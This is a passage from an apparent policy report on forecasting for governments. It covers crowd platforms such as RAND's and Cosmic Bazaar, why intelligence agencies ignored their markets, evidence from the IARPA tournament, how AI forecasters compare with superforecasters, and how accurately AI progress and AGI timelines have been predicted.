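RAND has kept the forecasting team but not the crowd of forecasters. The team advises researchers and officials on how to use forecasts from commercial platforms, breaks large questions into smaller ones, assembles panels of specialists, and trains staff. It also offers a method that combines probabilities with scenarios. In December 2025 one of RAND's researchers, Christopher Dictus, taught a class for government officials, the OECD's *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (2025). *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins,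 Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to the methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning, rather than as a new way of doing analysis.

RAND may no longer have seen much point in maintaining its own crowd of forecasters when it could use another platform's. It has already done so for a student contest on Metaculus with 21 policy questions. RAND lists a top prize of $927 for accuracy and $1,600 for comments that identified what might drive an outcome, which suggests that it valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. A government could take the same approach to AI, but it would have to commission the questions, since the AI markets on commercial exchanges are mostly bets on leaderboards.

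### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 and had an official owner from early on. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office is responsible for the quality of British intelligence analysis, runs or ran it. A year after it opened, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 of them took part each month, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time on subjects such as Taiwan, Arctic sea ice and Covid. Users could draw only on public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters.

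That year Cosmic Bazaar and INFER put identical questions on artificial intelligence, biofuels and the future of the internet to their separate crowds. This was a good idea because a difference between the two answers would reflect who was forecasting rather than how the question was worded. But the exercise was small. The leading participants on INFER had answered at most six questions each, and the set closed at the start of January 2024. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running.

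Ciocca and colleagues pointed to Cosmic Bazaar in 2022 as a success that the United States could learn from. The platform was then two years old, and the public figures show how many officials made forecasts, not how many used them. The American intelligence market had more than twice as many forecasters and still achieved almost nothing. Cosmic Bazaar did have one clear advantage, because the office that owned it was already responsible for the quality of analysis and did not need to find another office to adopt it.

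### Why officials did not use the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues tried to find out why the American agencies ignored their own market and the methods from the IARPA tournament. Between June 2021 and May 2022 they interviewed 25 people who had produced or read intelligence. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser and had a median of 12 years in government. The main question was how to get a new forecasting project past the research stage and make it permanent. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible explanations, and one answer could fall under more than one.

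| Explanation | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: no office in charge, no career benefit for analysts | 15 (60%) |
| Decision-makers not interested in numerical probabilities | 14 (56%) |
| Too little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 12 (48%) |
| Platforms hard to use | 2 (8%) |
| Methods hard to understand | 2 (8%) |

The order of the top three means little, since one to three people separate them. The gap between those three and the bottom two is much more convincing. There are two reasons for caution about the rest. First, the interviewers found most people through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, and Friedman and Horowitz had both published with the leaders of the team that won the IARPA tournament. Second, the interviewers asked mainly how to make future projects last, and treated the answers as explanations of past failure. For example,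 a recommendation to find a senior sponsor could count as evidence that decision-makers had lacked interest, which may well be true but is not quite what the person said.

Several interviewees explained that no agency has the job of introducing new analytic tools across the whole intelligence community. Ciocca and colleagues describe the same gap among research funders, who pay to develop a method but not to make it ready for another department to buy. Their list of American programmes includes nine from IARPA. Eight have a closing date, and none of those eight lasted more than about six years. The oldest programme on the list, the Political Instability Task Force, had been running since 1994. It forecasts unrest using statistics instead of crowd forecasts, and it belongs to the CIA, which has a lasting use for the results.

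Analysts had little to gain from taking part and possibly something to lose. A crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's judgment as much weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. Taking part also creates a record of who was wrong. Analysts are harder to score on ordinary intelligence reports, because under standards adopted in 2015 "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%. The market's forecasts were also difficult to cite under the rules for documenting sources. One former analyst had assumed that the users were "people who were bored" and had no proper job to do.

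Some of the interviews suggest that officials would have made little use of the market even if they had known how accurate it was. One official said that important foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought that the designers had made intelligence more accurate when they should have made it more useful. A third complained that the forecasts came without reasoning. RAND's platform largely addressed this last complaint with its 183,752 rationales, but it still closed. Explanations may be necessary, but they evidently did not create enough demand by themselves.

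Many of the interviewees who blamed lack of interest thought one senior champion, preferably with a budget, could solve the problem, because analysts would supply crowd forecasts if an important reader asked for them. This would probably work for as long as the champion stayed in the job. Sixty per cent of the interviewees also favoured a rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Such a rule could outlast a particular official, but opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality.

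Forecasting has already had a well-placed champion in Jason Matheny, who managed the programme behind SciCast at IARPA and was RAND's chief executive in the year it launched its platform. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) quotes him as saying that improving the accuracy of strategic forecasts by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given what the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost. If he is even roughly right, the agencies passed up forecasts worth far more than they cost. But Matheny was in charge of supplying forecasts, and the interviewees thought the champion should be someone who could put them in front of policymakers or demand to see them, such as an under secretary responsible for intelligence.

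## How accurate are markets, panels and AI forecasters?

Matheny's estimate matters only if governments can get better forecasts than their analysts already give them. Most of the evidence that this is possible comes from IARPA's tournament, in which research teams forecast the same world events between 2011 and 2015. IARPA collected their probabilities every day and scored them once it knew the outcomes. No team could pick easy questions or reinterpret its forecasts afterwards.

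### What won the IARPA tournament

The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put its lead over the official control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a lead of 30% to 70% over the other university teams, including those from Michigan and MIT. IARPA dropped those teams after two years.

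These percentages compare Brier scores. A 30% lead might mean a score of 0.14 against 0.20, which is a large difference, but it doesn't mean the project got 30% more questions right.

The project also experimented on its own volunteers. Tetlock and Gardner report that about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. Teamwork seems to have helped more, since teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. AI Impacts also quotes figures in which ordinary teams did about 10% better than the average of a crowd, markets did roughly 20% better than those teams, and teams of superforecasters did 15% to 30% better than markets. Multiplying these margins gives the superforecaster teams a Brier score 39% to 50% below that of the crowd average, although the margins may come from different seasons.

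Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times.

The project picked its superforecasters by their scores in one season and then put them in teams together. Their lead therefore reflects talent, better teammates and probably more effort. A government could do the same, but it would first need a season of scored questions to identify the best forecasters. Choosing people by their expertise is quicker and may work as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

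### Trading or just asking

In the Good Judgment Project, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade contracts in a market or to submit probabilities in a poll (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). Over two seasons and 261 questions, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probability for systematic errors. The polls did best in the early months of long questions, when a government preparing for a new technology would most want an answer.

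A market does some of this weighting automatically, because traders who have been right have more to bet with, but the organiser of a poll has to do it with a formula. Once the organiser does so, choosing between a market and a poll seems to matter less than choosing the forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later comparison by Atanasov and colleagues, found that markets and team polls were statistically tied, and that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger ordinary groups under both systems.

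The same work includes an experiment on market design with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Some traders traded with one another, as on a stock exchange, and others with an automated market maker. The automated market maker produced more accurate prices, particularly on questions with few traders. This is encouraging for a market on AI capabilities, where most questions would probably attract few traders.

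In another experiment, traders had to state their own probability before each trade. A weighted combination of these probabilities was at least as accurate as the market price, and combining them with the price was better than using the price alone. The traders evidently knew things they had not conveyed through their trades, so market organisers should probably ask for probabilities as well.

According to an opinion piece in the Jewish World Review, a recent programme run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency with the Ukrainian government polls 20,000 volunteers for forecasts, which the agency passes to Ukrainian intelligence.

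Small markets can be well calibrated. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 resolved markets with roughly a million trades over 12 years, an average of fewer than 900 trades per market. On average, the prices were within a percentage point of how often the events happened. But this is an operator's report on its own product, and the comparison in the title is weak because the three platforms have different questions and some questions are much easier than others.

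*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which markets on sport and film takings beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Alexander argues that these gains are larger than they sound. In sport, the market's gain over the model was half as large as the gain from knowing which two teams were playing and how good they were. Still, a sponsor ought to check how well a simple model performs before paying for a market.

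### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. David Ignatius wrote in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. The Washington Times (2014), citing NPR, repeated the claim as a finding about the best 1% of forecasters.

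Nobody has published the data behind Ignatius's column. The comparison people usually cite, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covers 139 forecasting questions from August 2013 to May 2014. Tim Oliver pointed out in a forum discussion that most of that period had not yet happened when Ignatius was writing. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* adds that fewer than 20% of the questions had closed by then, and suggests that Ignatius may have seen figures from the previous year.

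Goldstein's figures don't measure the accuracy of superforecasters alone. The Good Judgment Project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the 0.23 of the intelligence agencies' prediction market, but that method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Picking the best of several methods after the results are in also makes the project look more accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, which calls the 30% claim a misconception, attributes part of the gap to the project's formula for weighting forecasts, which it suggests worked better than a market.

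Tetlock gives some support to this last explanation. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that the project beat the classified market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market of outsiders. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, and access to classified information made little difference on these questions. Most of the gap would then come from the choice of forecasters and the method of combining their forecasts.

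Tetlock also wrote that he would make "a big reputational bet" that superforecasters beat the analysts in every year that allowed a comparison. He may be right, but much of the evidence is classified. In the published figures, a well-organised public poll beat the agencies' volunteer market, but those figures don't show how the poll would have done against analysts working on their own subjects.

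### The intelligence market against the analysts' reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to compare the accuracy of the agencies' market with that of their ordinary reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports, written jointly by several agencies, and posted them as questions on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. Stastny and Lehner then compared each estimate with the market price on the day the analyst made it.

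The market's average error, measured as the distance from the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. The market could draw on later news, because questions usually opened at least a month after the report was published. But when the readers adjusted their interpretation for current events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest on questions that opened more than 50 days after the report, where later news should have helped it most.

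*Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) reported a result from the same data that the original article had not. Before opening the reports, the five readers, working alone, made forecasts about as accurate as those of the market, which had thousands of members (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188). After reading the reports, they improved to 0.150, although their lead over the market could have been chance.

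Mandel also doubted that the readers could set aside their own opinions when they interpreted the reports, because the two were strongly correlated (0.52). Lehner and Stastny replied that any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be correlated. To allow for this, they compared each reader's opinions with other readers' interpretations. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both came from the same reader. The readers' opinions did affect their interpretations, but much less than Mandel had suggested. The reply does not explain why the market did no better than its five readers.

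Even answering every question with a confident "no" would have scored slightly better than the market. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, according to Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures, so those answers would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. The comparison is rough, because Mandel's scores give more weight to questions with more readers. Both the market and the reports greatly overestimated how often dramatic events would happen. Of the 15 events the market gave about a 70% chance, only four occurred.

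The study supports using numbers more strongly than it supports using markets. On 22 of the 83 questions where two or more analysts read the report, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. A minister could conclude from the same report that a war was unlikely or that it was nearly certain. The reports were still useful for their reasoning. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the report's forecast after reading it, and in 32 of those cases the new forecast was more accurate. An expert panel on AI should therefore publish both probabilities and written reasons.

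### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are commercial language models inside a program that guides them through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a system made by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent information, and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make their own forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

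In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a rival system from FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, with reasons and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Another company's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is impressive for the price, but nobody will know before 2040 whether any of them was right.

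A forecast from a human team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. For $10,000, a department could buy 1,250 AI forecasts at $8 each. It could ask the same question every morning, or word it ten different ways to see whether the answer changed.

The accuracy of AI forecasters seems to depend a great deal on whether they can research the question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search. On questions that resolved after the models' training, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216. Newer versions were no better than older ones. An official who asks a chatbot with no access to news should not expect the accuracy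 that the specialised companies advertise.

### Have they caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

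Parity here means that the test found no statistically significant difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap of the size observed could easily arise by chance. The institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its method of comparing them with newer systems grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

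Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. Its superforecasters had answered largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The objection is fair, given the IARPA tournament's findings about teams. A database could also settle some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

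A more serious problem is that the forecasters could see the market price when they answered the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than that price. They would have done better to copy it. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed a clear sign of improving on the price, and even their lead disappears under a correction for the number of entries tested. (Dominus thinks the correction is too strict for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.)

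The institute also runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On an index where a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the research tools of the leading systems, so the comparison exaggerates how much a good system depends on the market. But a government would often ask about AI risks that have no market price.

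The *Financial Times* got a similar result when it tested an AI system on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the system matched but did not beat the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

Metaculus has tested AI systems against a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. The lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the best bots, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

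The bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and AI systems. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, but one won on 5 September 2026. AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

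One contest depends heavily on luck, since each season has only about fifty questions. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring and was down to about fortieth partway through the summer. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best human forecasters. Even so, three independent tests now put the leading systems roughly level with very good humans. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now thinks they are close. (He works with Preseen.)

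### Trading profits

The companies also point to their winnings. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. FutureSearch reported a 6% gain on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. Another founder told Alexander that his system was beating the stock market by 25%.

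These figures come mainly from people who sell forecasts or trade on them, and traders who lost money have little reason to talk to journalists. A gain of $6,000 in three months could easily be luck. Summer's profit is much harder to explain as luck, but it doesn't show that his system is accurate on an average question. A trader can look through hundreds of markets and bet only where the price seems wrong, before anyone else does. Summer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his system had already taken the easy profits.

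### Where the tests stop

All these tests favour short, well-defined questions. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead. Good Judgment observed in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that ForecastBench's resolved questions lean towards the shortest periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. A government that wants to know about AI in 2032 is relying on extrapolation, whichever kind of forecaster it hires.

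AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts. An official choosing between policies might want to know how likely a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is with and without a rule that companies test their models before release. Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the questions. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but they had no current measurement.

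Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. A government might introduce testing because attacks had already increased, in which case testing would be associated with more attacks even if it helped reduce them. The institute has found a way to study this using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it many times to see what difference the change makes. They can then check whether an AI system predicted it. This test isn't possible with real events, which can't be replayed, though skill at Freeciv may not carry over to cyber policy.

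There is also reason to doubt AI forecasts about AI. Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like top human forecasters, have underestimated progress in the field. Their makers also have a commercial interest in the answers, and an accuracy score on elections or oil prices wouldn't reveal a slant on questions about AI regulation. Using several models gives only limited protection, because they tend to be wrong about the same things. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' errors on events after their training, so agreement among ten models is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

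### What this changes for a government

The case for paying a large human crowd to answer routine questions has become much weaker. A department that needs the probability of an event next spring can buy several AI forecasts for less than an hour-long meeting costs. Some governments have started to use them, and Mantic says it has worked for the British government. Money for human forecasters would probably be better spent on a small panel with a proven record, and on long-range and conditional questions, where nobody has shown that AI forecasters are as good as people.

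A department shouldn't choose a supplier by its leaderboard rank, but could instead run a small version of the IARPA tournament, giving AI systems, a panel and its own analysts the same questions before the answers exist. The questions should come from the department's own work, and some should have no market price to copy. The department should also score a crude benchmark, such as answering "no" to every question, since the intelligence market would have failed to beat it. The exercise would take about a year and need little money, though people would have to spend time writing and settling the questions.

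Accuracy alone is no longer a strong argument for subsidising a market, since well-run polls are at least as accurate. AI systems may also collect much of the subsidy. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told AFP that AI systems would soon dominate the public prediction markets, in a report that The Straits Times republished. The subsidy would not necessarily be wasted, because their trades would improve the market price. That price would also be useful to other AI forecasters, which currently do much better when they start from a market price.

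## How well have AI capabilities been forecast?

Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about elections, wars and prices, and their skill at those may not carry over to AI. The only way to check is to look at forecasting questions about AI that have since been resolved, and there are few of these. On most of them, forecasters expected too little progress, though some well-known forecasters have expected too much, and one group got several benchmark scores for 2025 nearly right.

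### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

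| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% earns 0.84.

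If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening. But a language model that improves at exam questions usually improves at reading and mathematics too, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. This looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones, though it was the mistake that mattered most to anyone planning AI policy in 2022.

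The experts' lead on AI may reflect higher expectations for their own field rather than better knowledge of it. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all these cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may be why the two groups tied overall.

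Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical member's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. But a department could reasonably draw the trend line first, which costs almost nothing, and then ask forecasters for their reasons to depart from it.

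### Predictions for the end of 2025

A different group did much better a few years later. The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
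| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

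Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, even though scores on all five rose a good deal during the year. Some participants answered before the survey showed the results of OpenAI's o3 model, so they started from lower figures for the first, second and fourth benchmarks. The worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some participants had thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because these might attract regulators, so part of the error came from misjudging how companies would behave rather than what their models could do.

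The forecasts of AI's wider effects were less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern barely changed, although forecasters expected it to quadruple. The $4.7 billion starting figure for revenue was a few months out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many participants expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

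The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same. OpenAI raised both. Participants gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI raised that one too. Many had doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

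These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even so, they underestimated revenue by a wide margin. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected them later. So far, then, accuracy in forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in judging whose date for human-level AI to believe.

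### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, the best model could solve none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert expected the top score on hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

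After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the panel's 2030 figure around the start of 2026. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

The conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. As a reader of the post pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two, so the panel was off by about three problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any of them, but the jump in its score exaggerates the improvement.

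METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a system completes at a given success rate. When LEAP's organisers opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and they asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to those of the other two groups.

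The experts' forecast for December implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, or one doubling about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues report in RAND's review that METR found the same pace for its 50% horizon between 2019 and 2025. The forecast therefore continued the old trend almost exactly, but the trend had probably sped up.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to understand. At the same pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. It seems that many experts expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow down, though the reasons aren't clear from the medians, and medians on two different questions may not reflect the views of any one person.

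The panel's members have raised their estimates of AI's importance. The organisers ask them to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which a 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among members who answered twice, nine months apart, the average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

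### Forecasters who expected too much

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research within a few years and improve very quickly. The group later graded the scenario's early predictions and judged that real progress had been slower. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system as capable as people at most kinds of work.

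Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice, since both dates are far earlier than most forecasters expected five years ago. But three years seems quite important for a government that has to pass a bill or set up a regulator.

Between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users also moved their forecast for "weakly general AI" to a later date. The question defines this as one system that passes a set of specific tests. As of July 2026, the forecast was August 2028.

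These revisions have gone in both directions. *A visualization of changing AI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the dates given by individual forecasters. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone on the chart who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In August, Kokotajlo's group reported in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had also moved slightly earlier. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A forecast built this way will shift whenever a new AI model does unusually well or badly on METR's tests.

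The chart's author observes that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she can, she should have made the change already. By that standard, it is reassuring that individuals have revised their forecasts in both directions. The large surveys of AI researchers look worse, because their dates for human-level AI have moved earlier in every round.

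### Why dates for general AI are decades apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four of these surveys since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2059, then 2047, and 2042 in the latest.

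| Who answered | What they were dating | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2024) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2024) | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts (2026) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters (2026) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
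| Metaculus users (early 2026) | An AI system meets the site's criteria for AGI | about 2033 |

The forecasts in the first two rows come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. This is strange, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would remain impossible to automate, let alone for half a century. The survey's organisers aren't sure why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the framing of the questions contribute. The two answers can't both be taken literally, and newspapers usually quote only the earlier one.

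Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The eight-year gap between the AI Impacts survey (2042) and the LEAP panel (2050) is smaller than that, so an official can infer very little from it about whether the two groups disagree.

LEAP's demanding definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as the human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is only 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40%. The overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

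Members are also forecasting what other panellists will say, which easily causes confusion. After readers noticed an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had handled an earlier question of this type, the institute revised both its post *Introducing LEAP* and the underlying report.

An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Under this looser definition, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small and its respondents may be unusual, but the definition alone could account for much of the difference from LEAP.

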